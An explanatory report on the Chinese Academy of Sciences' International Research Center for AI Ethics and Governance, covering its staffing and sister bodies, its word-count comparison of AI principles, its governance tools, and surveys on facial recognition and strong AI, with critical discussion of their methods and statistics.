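# The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences

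## What the center is and how its work can be identified

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is a small research group in Beijing that studies how people should build, use and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). It is hosted by the Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's state-run national science academy. Yi Zeng, a professor of AI at the institute, directs the center. The center compares ethical codes for AI, surveys opinion in China, scores countries on how they govern AI and drafts codes of its own. Some of this work concerns harm that AI already does, such as loss of privacy, and some concerns the risk that AI could wipe out humanity. It is hard to tell how the center divides its attention between the two, partly because the same few people publish under several names.

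### Mission, people and money

The center's stated aim is for AI development to benefit humanity and the natural world, and it lists three lines of research toward this aim. The first is to link and analyze the ethical principles that organizations around the world have published for AI and robots. The second is to develop governance platforms, which are online services that help AI developers avoid technical and ethical risks. The third is to build technical models of ethical AI, which the center describes as AI with "low risk, high safety and commonly accepted morality."

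The center builds AI, which is a little odd for an ethics center. It does so because Zeng also runs a laboratory, at the same institute, that designs AI systems modeled on the brain. *Yi Zeng*, a profile from the lab's software project, BrainCog, lists both posts. He also sits on expert groups at the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization. In 2018 he helped start a course on the philosophy and ethics of AI at the academy's university, where more than 80% of the participants came from engineering schools.

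The center's undated *Team* page lists sixteen people at the academy and its university: Zeng, seven research fellows, seven students and interns, and a secretary. All seven research fellows hold posts at the Institute of Automation. Five more people, called "collaborating fellows," work at universities in Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. Two of the research fellows, Cunqing Huangfu and Enmeng Lu, a research engineer, often write with Zeng. The three wrote *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), which set out a way to compare ethical codes, and were still working together on the center's country scores in 2025.

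The funding these authors acknowledge comes from the Chinese state. A research center of the Ministry of Science and Technology supported the 2018 paper. A national science and technology program paid for the first edition of the country scores, which Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) published as *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*. The same program and Beijing's municipal science commission paid for the second edition, Zeng, Lu and colleagues' *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*. These grants were for particular studies and the authors give no sums, so the center's budget is unknown. The source of the money is relevant wherever the center grades governments, because the Chinese government is one of those it grades.

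### When the center began

The center gives no founding date. One of the oldest posts on its website, *Establishing a China-UK Initiative for AI Ethics and Governance* (24 April 2019), is about a different body, the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance (ChinUK). The post's wording is nearly the same as the center's current description of itself, which refers to "different countries" instead of China and the UK. ChinUK had two lines of research, one comparing principles and the other on technical models. The platforms were added later.

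ChinUK officially opened on 4 November 2019. According to the center's launch notice, the Institute of Automation partnered with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at Cambridge, with Zeng and the philosopher Huw Price leading the two sides. All six of ChinUK's research fellows are also research fellows of the center.

The present name appears later. Zeng (2021) listed four posts under *Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence is not a Zero-Sum Game*, published on the website in February of that year, and the center was not among them. Later in 2021 the center co-organized a workshop under its present name with Cambridge and Tsinghua University. *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) dates the workshop to 4 December, which makes it the earliest activity under the name with an exact date. By June 2022 the state newspaper China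 Daily was also using the name. In *Analyst seeks bigger role for AI in development*, Zhang (2022) introduced Zeng as the center's director.

So the name probably came into use between February and December 2021. But people sometimes leave positions out of author notes, and the center may have existed on paper before anyone used its name in public. Most likely, ChinUK expanded into an international center and kept its staff and much of its text, though the center counts ChinUK among its own efforts.

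### One group, several names

Zeng leads other organizations that share staff and reports with the center. Three of these sister bodies matter most:

- The Center for Long-term AI, of which Zeng is founding director. It holds the copyright to both editions of the country scores.
- The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, of which Zeng is founding dean.
- The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which Zeng directs. The Institute of Automation runs it together with Peking University and Beijing Normal University. Its subject is the control of very advanced AI, up to and including systems more capable than people, as a partner lab explains in Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

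The AGILE Index, the short name for the country scores, is the clearest example of how these names overlap. The 2024 edition lists two publishers, the Center for Long-term AI and the center. The 2025 edition adds Beijing-AISI and the Key Laboratory to those two. It also gives an affiliation for each of the twelve researchers who worked under Zeng. Four belong to Beijing-AISI, three to the Key Laboratory, three to the Institute of Automation and two to the Center for Long-term AI. None is listed under the center, although its name is on the cover. Between the two editions, Lu's affiliation changed from the Institute of Automation to Beijing-AISI, while Huangfu's stayed the same.

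Zeng's title varies in the same way. He signed the Center for AI Safety's public statement on extinction risk as head of his laboratory. Three years later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns on the same risk, cited that signature in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) but called him the center's director. Other documents from 2026 use neither title. His biographical note in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists the academy and Beijing-AISI, and he co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) for Beijing-AISI. It seems more likely that Zeng now does this work under another organization's name than that the center has stopped addressing the subject.

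The same people usually did the work whichever organization's name is on it, so this report identifies the center's work by name, which is a cruder test but one anyone can check. A work counts as the center's if the center's name is on it or if the center published it on its own website. Work by the same people under any other name is attributed to that name.

Most cases are easy to classify. Both editions of the AGILE Index count as the center's work because it co-produced them. Zeng's *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024) also counts. He signed it as head of both Beijing-AISI and the center, and the center posted it on its site. The World Internet Conference report does not count.

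Older material on the site is harder to attribute. In 2020 a research center at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a separate institute, ran a survey on facial recognition with ChinUK. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance later reissued the report in its *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*. The survey counts under the rule, but credit for running it belongs to the Beijing Academy's research center and ChinUK.

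A document's inclusion in one of the center's lists does not by itself make it the center's work. *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications* lists documents that the center's scientists led or took an active part in, and some of these were written by large international committees. The list includes UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics because Zeng was one of the 24 experts who drafted it, but the recommendation is UNESCO's. It also includes the Beijing AI Principles of 2019, as earlier work that Zeng led at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

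Which work is counted as the center's affects how concerned with catastrophe it appears. The Key Laboratory exists to study the control of superintelligence, so including its papers would make the center look much more occupied with catastrophe. Including the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in medicine, which Zeng also worked on, would make it look less so.

### Principles, harms, risks and alignment

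AI principles are short published lists of values or rules that an organization says AI should follow. Google, Microsoft and Sony have issued such lists. A Chinese government committee on which Zeng sits published eight principles in 2019, including fairness, respect for privacy, shared responsibility and "agile governance," which means the rules should change as the technology does. Such lists are usually statements of intent, with no penalty for ignoring them.

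Present harms are damage that AI systems already do: loss of privacy, bias, fraud, and unsafe products. Zeng discussed several of them in *Yi Zeng* (Jia, 2020), an interview for a Chinese science journal. He explained that AI systems learn from records of how people have behaved, so if those people were prejudiced, the systems learn the prejudice too. He also worried about errors. An image recognition system once mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a gun, and Zeng asked his interviewer to imagine a monitoring system making that mistake about a ten-year-old holding the turtle. His 2021 article gives an example involving privacy. Schools and universities in China had installed software to read students' facial expressions in class, and the system was suspended after education departments and members of the public objected.

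Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a whole society or all of humanity. Its extreme form is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In his 2024 article, Zeng asks countries to cooperate on current AI risks and to prepare together for "potential catastrophic or existential risks" from advanced systems. MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council that the risk of AI causing human extinction exists in both the short and long term.

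Some topics, such as military AI, involve both present harm and possible catastrophe. Armies already use AI, so its failures are a present harm. The center's website also carries draft principles on military AI that warn of a lower threshold for war, and a war between great powers would be a catastrophe.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. Zeng described the idea to Jia without using the word when he said that designers must make sure AI models act as we want and avoid harmful side effects. He distinguished this from security, which means withstanding deliberate attacks on a system. "Superalignment," the word in the Key Laboratory's name, is the same problem for AI that is more capable than the people supervising it. A paper with "alignment" in its title could be about either kind of risk, because a hiring program that marks down women applicants and an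 imagined superintelligence that takes over would both be doing something their owners presumably don't want.

### Kinds of evidence

The center's comparisons of AI principles are counts of what organizations have written. They can show, for example, that most codes mention privacy and few mention superintelligence, but not whether a company that mentions privacy actually protects it.

How well a survey reflects what the Chinese public thinks depends on who the respondents were and how the researchers found them. People who volunteer to fill in a long questionnaire about AI probably care more about AI than most people do.

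The country scores are composite indexes, which researchers make by putting many separate measurements on a common scale and averaging them. If one country gets 90 out of 100 for research and 30 for legislation, and another gets 60 for each, both average 60. Counting legislation twice, which would be easy to defend, lowers the first country's score to 50 and leaves the second's at 60. An index is a convenient way to summarize many facts, but the ranking depends partly on choices about what to measure and how much weight to give it. Many of the measurements also record whether a law or strategy exists, which is easier to establish than whether it works.

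The principles that the center drafts itself are evidence of what their writers value and worry about. The drafts are useful for finding out where the center's attention goes, but not for finding out how large a risk is.

In one experiment, Zeng's team gave software agents a simple theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent sees, believes or wants, so that they could keep other agents out of danger. A result like this can show that a mechanism works in the small simulated world where the researchers tested it. Applying it to a commercial AI system takes further experiments.

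The remaining items are essays, speeches and committee seats, which make up much of the center's home page. The essays are good evidence of Zeng's opinions. A committee seat is evidence that he was present, but showing that he changed the outcome would require more, such as earlier drafts or testimony from other members.

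## Comparing AI principles and collecting cases online

The center's comparison of AI principles began in 2018, when Zeng, Lu and Huangfu counted words in the principles published by companies, governments and professional societies to see how much they overlapped. They named both their method and the online database they built with it Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles (LAIP). The center's later online tools include one for checking AI products for risks and another that collects examples of AI projects with social or environmental effects.

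### How LAIP compares documents

For *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, the authors collected 27 documents. They accepted only general principles set out item by item, and left out technical standards and older rules for robots. Thirteen of the documents came from universities, professional bodies and non-profits, four from governments and ten from companies. They kept the words that state each principle, usually just its title, plus any comments needed to understand it.

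They then settled on ten topics and chose keywords for each by hand. One topic, AGI/ASI, covers artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, and artificial superintelligence, which would outdo people at that work.

| Topic | Some of its keywords |
|---|---|
| Humanity | dignity, well-being, freedom |
| Collaboration | partnership, dialogue |
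| Share | equity, inequality |
| Fairness | bias, justice |
| Transparency | explainable, audit |
| Privacy | personal information, informed |
| Security | cyberattack, hacks |
| Safety | test, human control |
| Accountability | responsibility |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, superintelligence |

A search for these exact words would miss a document that promises to be "fair" but never uses the word "fairness." So the authors expanded the lists with word2vec, a technique that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. They used vectors that Google had trained on news articles. Words that writers use in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the authors measured the similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

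similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two vectors. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If "fairness" were (3, 1), "unfair" (2, 1) and "price" (1, 3), then "fairness" and "unfair" would score 7/√50, or about 0.99, while "fairness" and "price" would score 6/10, or 0.6.

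For each keyword, this gave a list of candidate words ranked from most to least similar. The authors cut each list at the first word with an obviously different meaning. They also added some phrases with similar meanings. "Fairness" gained "fair," "fairer," "unfair" and "unfairness" this way.

A person therefore decides where to cut off each keyword's list. Suppose the list for "safety" ran "safe," "unsafe," "hygiene," "reliability." Someone who thinks "hygiene" is off topic would stop there and lose "reliability," which would have been useful.

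The last step is to score each document's topic coverage, which is the share of the ten topics it mentions. A topic counts if any of its terms appears once. For example, a company's complete principles might read, "Our systems will be fair. We will protect personal information and audit our products." Under the original keywords, this document covers privacy and, because of "audit," transparency, so its coverage is 20%. The expanded list also matches "fair," which raises coverage to 30%.

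The authors found many more topics with the expanded lists and concluded that the expansion made the analysis more accurate. That doesn't quite follow, since some of the extra matches could be wrong. To find out, they would have needed people to read the documents, mark the topics and compare the results with the computer's, but they report no such check.

### What the two rankings reward

The authors ranked the documents by topic coverage and again by keyword coverage. They define only topic coverage, but keyword coverage appears to be the same calculation applied to individual keywords. A document ranks high on topics if it touches on many subjects, however briefly, while one that discusses only a few subjects in detail can still rank high on keywords by using many of them.

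The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which Zeng's own group had written, mention eight of the ten topics, which ties them for seventh place. They rank only 16th on keywords because they don't go into much detail. The principles of SAP, a German software company, rank 10th on keywords, with a lot about collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, but tie for 14th on topics. They seem to omit sharing, accountability and AGI/ASI.

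Only one topic separates seventh place from 14th. If SAP missed three topics, it covered seven, against eight for the Harmonious Principles. If ties were counted in the usual way, seven documents must have scored eight. SAP could have joined them by using the word "superintelligence" once. Long documents also have an advantage in both rankings because they contain more words.

The authors ask readers not to treat low coverage as a failing, since an organization may have chosen a different emphasis. This seems right. One of the 27 documents is a set of principles on algorithmic transparency and accountability from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. It would be strange to criticize that document for leaving out superintelligence.

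### Differences between publishers, and three recommendations

Companies mentioned collaboration more than other publishers did, and privacy and security less. Governments mentioned security more, but they mentioned accountability significantly less than the academic and non-profit group did. The authors guess that privacy and security are sensitive subjects for companies, and that companies may talk about collaboration because they would benefit from it and have less of it than academics do. Another possibility is that promising to collaborate commits a company to little, and word counts can't show which explanation is right.

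The groups are also small and somewhat arbitrary, so moving two or three documents could change the results. Two of the four government documents come from the same Japanese ministry, and the others from Britain's House of Lords and a European advisory group on ethics. None comes from the American or Chinese government. Microsoft and IBM each appear twice among the companies, alongside OpenAI, which called itself a non-profit at the time. The non-profit group includes the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies.

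Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The authors marked a difference as significant when a t-test gave a p-value below 0.05, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time if the groups did not really differ. With ten topics and three pairs of groups, there are up to 30 gaps to test, so one or two could pass by chance. The authors mention no correction for this. Their findings about publishers are worth following up with more documents, but I wouldn't rely much on them.

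The paper ends with three recommendations. The first is that universities and companies should pay more attention to safety, which the paper says many AI companies have not taken seriously. That claim is hard to infer from a word count, and hard to reconcile with the paper's warning that a missing topic may only reflect a different emphasis. The differences it describes between publishers concern security, which it lists separately from safety.

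The second recommendation is to plan early for AGI and superintelligence, so that people can prepare for the risks. Here the count does support the premise, because most of the documents never mention either. But it probably overstates the omission a little, because "human control" is a safety keyword, so a document that discussed AI escaping human control without using the word "superintelligence" would be counted under safety. The count can't settle whether such lists ought to discuss superintelligence, which is a question of priorities.

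The third recommendation is to move from "human-centered" principles to "harmonious" ones, which would regard both people and future AI as cognitive living systems. None of the ten topics measures harmony. The recommendation comes from the authors' own philosophy, which they had already put into the Harmonious Principles.

### What counting words misses

Several words caused the authors trouble because their meaning varies between documents. The Asilomar AI Principles, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published in 2017, use "race" to mean an arms race, a topic that belongs under collaboration. A list from UNI Global Union, an international trade union body, uses the word alongside gender and sexual orientation, so there it belongs under fairness. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence asks its members for "self-improvement", but the same term is a reason for caution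 when it refers to an AI system improving itself.

Even "transparency" can serve two purposes. Explanations of a system's decisions can help people judge whether it treated them fairly, or help engineers trace a fault and keep the system under control. The Asilomar principles have a separate item for each purpose, but most of the other documents cover only one or don't distinguish between them.

Other keywords in the table can cause similar miscounts. "Informed" is included because of informed consent, but a promise to support "an informed public debate" would also count as a mention of privacy.

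A bigger limitation is that the method detects which topics a document covers, but not the writer's views on them. A company that wrote "we see no need to plan for superintelligence" would be scored as covering AGI/ASI. The topic scores also hide disagreements between real documents. The engineering society IEEE recommended that AI should not have rights equal to human rights for the foreseeable future, while the Japanese society's code sets a condition on which an AI could become "a member or a quasi-member of society." The authors found these disagreements by reading the documents, and cite them as a reason to consider many different lists of principles.

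Researchers at the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic worked more slowly, assessing 32 documents individually, recording up to 80 data points about each, and looking at whether it drew on ethics or on human rights law. Human readers are unlikely to mistake a mention of an arms race for one of racial bias, but adding another document to LAIP takes little work, which matters when new ones keep appearing.

The comparison also has a mild conflict of interest, because the people who chose the topics and keywords belonged to the group that wrote one of the documents, the Harmonious Principles. A team tends to choose topics it cares about, and its own principles are likely to mention them. This may have helped the Harmonious Principles on topic coverage, though they ranked only 16th on keywords. The researchers don't discuss this problem, but they argue that no list is complete and that the lists should complement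 each other, which makes the rankings less important. An outside team could check for bias by choosing its own keywords and repeating the count.

### The database since 2018

The center's 2019 announcement, also titled *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, explains that users can list documents and compare them by keyword, topic or paragraph. Users can search for a term, or enter a paragraph to find principles with a similar meaning.

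The collection grew quickly. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, a set of slides from November 2020, Zeng counted at least 76 proposals worldwide by the end of October. None covered more than 70% of the "finer topics" in the slides, though in 2018 one document had covered all ten broader topics. The results are compatible, because narrower topics are harder to cover. If "privacy" is split into consent, data storage and deletion, a document that mentions only consent goes from covering the whole topic to covering one of three.

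Other scholars have used comparisons like this as evidence of agreement. In *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, Wu, Huang and Gong (2020) cite a topic analysis of more than 20 proposals, done by researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. This is probably the LAIP paper. They take five common themes from it: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. AGI is not among them, as would be expected in a list of what most documents share. They write that researchers, regulators and practitioners around the world widely agree on these five themes.

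In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that different cultures are creating a shared AI ethics through contact with each other. The evidence is the LAIP database, which by then held over 100 documents. Younas finds ten recurring themes in it, including fairness, privacy, safety, sustainability and human dignity, and takes them as a sign of deep convergence.

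Younas describes the themes as "our own interpretive reading" of the database's keyword categories, and gives no new count of which cultures' documents mention what. LAIP's makers chose those categories to link documents to each other, and most of Younas's themes closely match the ten topics of 2018. The themes therefore reflect what the makers were looking for, and the makers started from a narrow set of documents. Of the original 27, four were Japanese, one was Chinese, and nearly all the rest came from North America or Europe.

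Younas replies to the objection that shared words can hide different meanings. Fairness may mean equity in a Western rights-based tradition, social harmony in a Confucian one and divine justice in Islamic law, but Younas thinks it is enough that all three recognize fairness as a question worth addressing together. This is much weaker than agreement on what fairness means, and a regulator could not use it to decide what to do. Younas also points out that many documents now cite or echo each other. That could reflect the intercultural dialogue the theory describes, or drafters copying from well-known lists. Someone would have to trace particular phrases from one document to the next to find out which.

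The same paper contains an argument about catastrophic risk that does not depend on LAIP. Younas holds that the fear of AI as a powerful new species is mostly a Western narrative, and that other traditions have accounts of powerful beings who arrive, play a part and leave. The examples include the Mahdi and the Dajjal in Islamic accounts of the end times, as well as the dinosaurs. Not all of these are comforting, since the Dajjal is a deceiver who brings great suffering and the dinosaurs went extinct. Younas adds that legitimate risks still deserve attention. The argument may help explain why people react differently to warnings about AI, but it has little bearing on whether the warnings are correct.

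The center still lists LAIP among its projects. Younas's figure shows that the database kept growing after 2020, but not when anyone last added a document.

### AI Governance Online and two smaller tools

Developers can use LAIP to see what other organizations have promised. AI Governance Online is meant to help them check an actual system. According to the center's *Projects* page, people working on an AI project, product or service can use it to evaluate their system for technical, ethical and social risks, and they then receive an automated report along with relevant cases and suggestions.

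The description doesn't specify what information the user enters, how the software turns it into a judgment, or how many people have used the service. If the report depends on the developer's own answers, a developer who hasn't noticed a bias problem will probably get a report that doesn't mention one. The center gives no results from the service, and it is unknown whether the service still runs.

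The same page lists two smaller projects. The Cultural Interactions Engine links UNESCO World Heritage sites that resemble each other. In one example, generative AI compares the fossil sites of early humans in South Africa with the Peking Man site near Beijing. The AI Carbon Efficiency Observatory uses published papers and projects to estimate whether what an AI application achieves justifies its carbon emissions.

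### The AI for SDGs Think Tank

The AI for SDGs Think Tank is a website that collects AI projects affecting the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). These are 17 targets, on matters such as hunger, health and climate, that 193 countries agreed on in 2015. The site's stated purpose covers harmful effects as well as helpful ones.

The site is another example of overlapping work under several names. The center lists it as its own project, but *Areas for future action in responsible AI* (2025), from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, credits it to a research center at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which launched it in 2020 with thirteen founding experts from eight countries. The OECD document is dated 2025, but it describes the site as being in its early stages and was evidently written around 2020.

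Anyone can submit a project by following the site's guidelines. The site's team scores each one on a common rating scheme, and visitors can search the collection by goal or by topic. *AI for Good and the SDGs* (Stahl, 2023) gives the example of an Irish project that used satellite and other remote sensing data to train models that identify farming practices linked to the decline of bees. The site filed it under the goals of zero hunger and life on land.

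The OECD assessment praised the search interface and the common scheme, and counted more than 215 projects. It also found that the collection was not comprehensive, the rating scheme was not transparent, and the site's impact was unclear. Coverage was especially low for the Global South and for the Middle East and North Africa. Such gaps are hard to avoid with open submission, because projects are included only if their supporters have heard of the site. The number of entries from a country is therefore a poor guide to how much useful AI work is done there.

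Open submission is also an awkward way to find harm, since few people will submit their own project as a bad example. Stahl describes how seasonal climate forecasts, which were meant to help poor farmers prepare for drought, led lenders in Zimbabwe and Brazil to refuse them credit. In Peru, a forecast of a weak fishing season sped up layoffs. Someone rating such a project on its aims and technology would probably have liked it, because the harm came from how banks and employers used the forecasts.

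According to a later Chinese-language report on Nankai University's website, the collection had more than 400 cases from 57 countries, covering all 17 goals. The report appears to date from 2025, so the collection grew by roughly 40 cases a year. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI for Sustainable Development Goals (AI4SDGs) Think Tank* (2023), a directory entry last changed in April 2025, marks the site as active. Together, these sources suggest that the site was still running in 2025, though a directory label is weak evidence.

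Zeng's team also searched the research literature for papers that connect AI to the goals, and the share it found has risen steeply:

- In December 2020, Zeng put it at 0.1% of more than 8 million papers on AI and computer science, in a speech covered by Pandaily's *UNDP Supports Tsinghua University in Organizing Global Dialogue on AI Cooperation*.
- In June 2022, Zhang reported a figure of about 1% of the English-language literature on AI.
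- Zeng, in *Capacity Building of Digitalization and AI for a Sustainable and Shared Future*, an undated set of slides prepared for the Center for Long-term AI and the academy, gives 65,035 out of 2,561,282 AI papers, or about 2.5%.

This 25-fold increase partly reflects a change in the denominator, so it doesn't measure growth in researchers' interest. The first figure is a share of all computer science papers, more than three times as many papers as the last figure is based on. The number of papers counted as concerning the goals also rose about eightfold, from about 8,000 (0.1% of 8 million) to the total in the slides. Some of these are new papers, but the team most likely also changed how it decides that a paper concerns the goals. None of the three sources explains how the team decides this.

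Zeng used the 2022 figure to argue that most AI developers ignore the goals. But the slides also show that 2.1% of some 10 million papers on information and communication technology concerned the goals. AI researchers were therefore doing slightly better than the wider field, which weakens the argument. A paper can also be useful for health or farming without mentioning the UN's goals.

Zhang reported that AI had contributed most to health and education, which are also profitable fields, while life in the sea and on land got little attention. According to the slides, Chinese papers were 97% more likely than average to deal with marine life and 33% less likely to deal with climate action, while British papers were 27% more likely to deal with climate action. These are relative figures, so China's lead on marine life could still amount to a small number of papers.

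## Surveys in China on facial recognition, strong AI and the pause letter

Lists of AI principles record the views of organizations, so Zeng's group and its partners ran three online surveys between 2020 and 2023 to find out what individuals think. The first was about facial recognition, which was already common in China, and the other two were about much more capable AI. Respondents to all three were self-selected, so the results don't represent the Chinese public. The answers can still show what reasons people give and how the same people respond to different questions.

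### What the team feared from facial recognition

The team set out its own view of facial recognition before surveying others. In *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2019) accept that the technology has good uses, such as finding missing children, and discuss five problems: privacy, security, accuracy, bias and freedom.

Their main example for privacy is SenseNets, a company in Shenzhen that left a database of more than 2.5 million personal records unprotected. A leak of face data is worse than a leak of passwords because people can't change their faces. On security, they describe researchers who confused a leading face recognition system by putting a printed paper sticker on a hat. On bias, they cite a test in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to arrest photos. People of color made up 39% of the false matches but only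 20% of Congress.

To assess accuracy, they use figures from the police in South Wales, whose system produced 2,470 matches, of which 2,297, or about 93%, were wrong. The share of passers-by misidentified is a different measure. For example, a camera might scan 100,000 people, 100 of whom the police are looking for. If it spots 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or 999 people, about 92% of its alerts are false, even though it classified 99% of the crowd correctly. The high Welsh figure may therefore be due more to how rare wanted people are than to how bad the software was.

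Zeng and colleagues object most firmly to facial recognition in classrooms. China Pharmaceutical University had reportedly brought in software to take attendance and monitor behavior. A photo also spread online of Megvii, a large facial recognition company, demonstrating a product that tracked how often students raised their hands or leaned over their desks. Zeng and colleagues argue that emotions are too complex to read from points on a face, that students would start acting for the camera, and that teachers would look at statistics instead of at their students. They also apply Confucius's rule that you should not do to others what you would not want done to you. The same software could monitor teachers, who presumably wouldn't want that.

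The paper's remedies are mostly technical. It recommends more accurate and fairer models, safer databases, training on encrypted data, and checks for ethical risks from design through to use. It also recommends letting people withdraw their consent. A company can easily delete a photo from its database, but training on the photo has already changed the model's internal numbers. Removing that influence may mean training the model again, so engineers need a way to remove it with less computation.

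None of these remedies would answer the objection from Confucius, because even a perfectly accurate and secure classroom camera would still monitor students. Rules that cover only faces would also leave gaps. One system cited in the paper distinguished East Asian from South American people with about 80% accuracy using only the way they walked.

### The 2020 facial recognition survey

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ran its survey with ChinUK and Schwarzman College, a graduate college at Tsinghua University. Early in 2020, during the COVID-19 epidemic, the partners invited people to comment on facial recognition in daily life and in public health emergencies. The academy's invitation, *Facial Recognition and Public Health Management Survey*, promised that the results would be published as white papers or open-access articles.

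The results were published, almost certainly in *Facial Recognition and Public Health*, a report by Zeng and colleagues that the Beijing Academy's research center issued on 4 May 2020. The subject, publisher and date all fit the invitation. Curtis (2020) cites the report in *Inflection Points*, a paper for the Asia Society, and writes that respondents overwhelmingly supported using facial recognition during public health crises but worried about the privacy of their data. Curtis gives no sample size or percentages, so it is unclear how large the majority was.

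How the partners recruited people may have affected the result. The English invitation linked to a Google form, which people in mainland China can't normally open, so the partners probably had another way to reach Chinese respondents. The invitation also mentioned twice that facial recognition played "an active role," once in security and daily life and once in controlling epidemics, and it warned of hidden dangers to privacy and security. People who had just read this during an epidemic were probably more favorable to facial recognition than they would have been a year earlier.

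Other Chinese surveys from the period got quite different answers by asking about different settings or about abuse:

- In late 2019, a research institute asked 6,152 people about facial recognition at transport hubs, schools, housing complexes and shopping malls. Most were concerned about financial fraud and faked videos, as Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, reported.
- In October 2020, over 60% of respondents to a survey by a Guangzhou newspaper and a task force on personal data thought that people were abusing the technology. About 30% had lost privacy or property through leaks or misuse of face data, according to Global Times' *Many think facial recognition technologies are being abused* (2020).
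- In January 2021, 87.46% of 1,515 people opposed facial recognition in commercial areas. A think tank at the newspaper Beijing News ran that survey, which The Star's *Survey* (2021) describes.

These answers are compatible with the 2020 result, since someone can reasonably accept a camera that helps to contain an epidemic but object to one that helps a shop recognize its customers. The Cyberspace Administration of China has since set limits on the technology. Its *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* require apps and websites to offer another way of proving identity, and require face data to stay on the device that collected it. They exempt research and the training of AI models.

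Some people may also hesitate to criticize a technology that the police use. Researchers can estimate this caution with a list experiment. They give one group a list of harmless statements and a second group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask each person only how many they agree with. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has had to admit it. In China, 94% of respondents said they backed President Xi Jinping when asked directly, but support was nearly 30 percentage points lower in a list experiment, according to USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California. Facial recognition in shops is a much safer subject, and the 87% who opposed it evidently felt able to say so. Police cameras are probably a more sensitive subject than shop cameras but a less sensitive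 one than Xi.

### Whether strong AI is possible and desirable

The center and the Center for Long-term AI collected answers to the second survey from 18 May to 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports the results. The researchers posted 13 questions online and shared them on the messaging app WeChat, including in groups of friends. People answered anonymously and could skip questions. The team received 1,049 questionnaires and kept 1,032. The respondents included 63 distinguished experts, whom the team invited with the help of the Beijing Academy and three Chinese professional societies for computing, AI and automation.

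The questionnaire's definition of "strong AI" covered both artificial general intelligence, which had to adapt to its surroundings as well as do everything humans can, and superintelligence. This was slightly unfortunate, because a respondent who thought human-level AI would be safe and superintelligence would be deadly couldn't say so. Philosophers also use "strong AI" to mean a machine with a real mind, and some respondents seem to have understood it that way. They thought strong AI was impossible because machines can't have consciousness or emotions, though the definition required neither.

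More than 76% of AI researchers and developers believed that strong AI was achievable, and people in other fields gave similar answers. The report compares the whole sample with the invited experts on most of the other questions:

| Statement | All respondents | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop strong AI | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
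| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 69% | 76% |

If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of the sample thought both that strong AI threatened human existence and that people should build it, since the 77% and 68% in the first two rows add up to 145%. These views can be consistent. The question about existential risk gave no probabilities, so a person who put the chance of extinction at 1% and one who put it at 50% could both say yes. The first might think the benefits were worth the risk. Others may have assumed that researchers would make strong AI safe before anyone switched it on.

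Respondents also described the risks and benefits in their own words. Loss of control was the most common worry, and some expected AI to enslave or destroy humanity. Many mentioned unemployment, unfairness and a wider gap between rich and poor. About 73% named a benefit, most often higher productivity. Another 23% left the question blank, and 4% saw no clear benefit or thought the harm would be greater.

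The evidence for differences between professions is weaker. Among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, 64% wanted people to develop strong AI, the lowest share of any group. Zeng and Sun attribute this to greater concern about ethics and safety. But the sample included only 55 of these scholars (5.33%), of whom 35 said yes, and seven more would have brought the group up to the average.

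People outside AI were more likely than AI professionals to see an existential risk. The authors describe both AI professionals and the invited experts as more optimistic than other participants. This is only partly true of the experts, who were slightly more likely than the sample as a whole to see an existential risk. The percentages imply that 44 of 61 experts saw one, so two or three different answers would have removed the difference.

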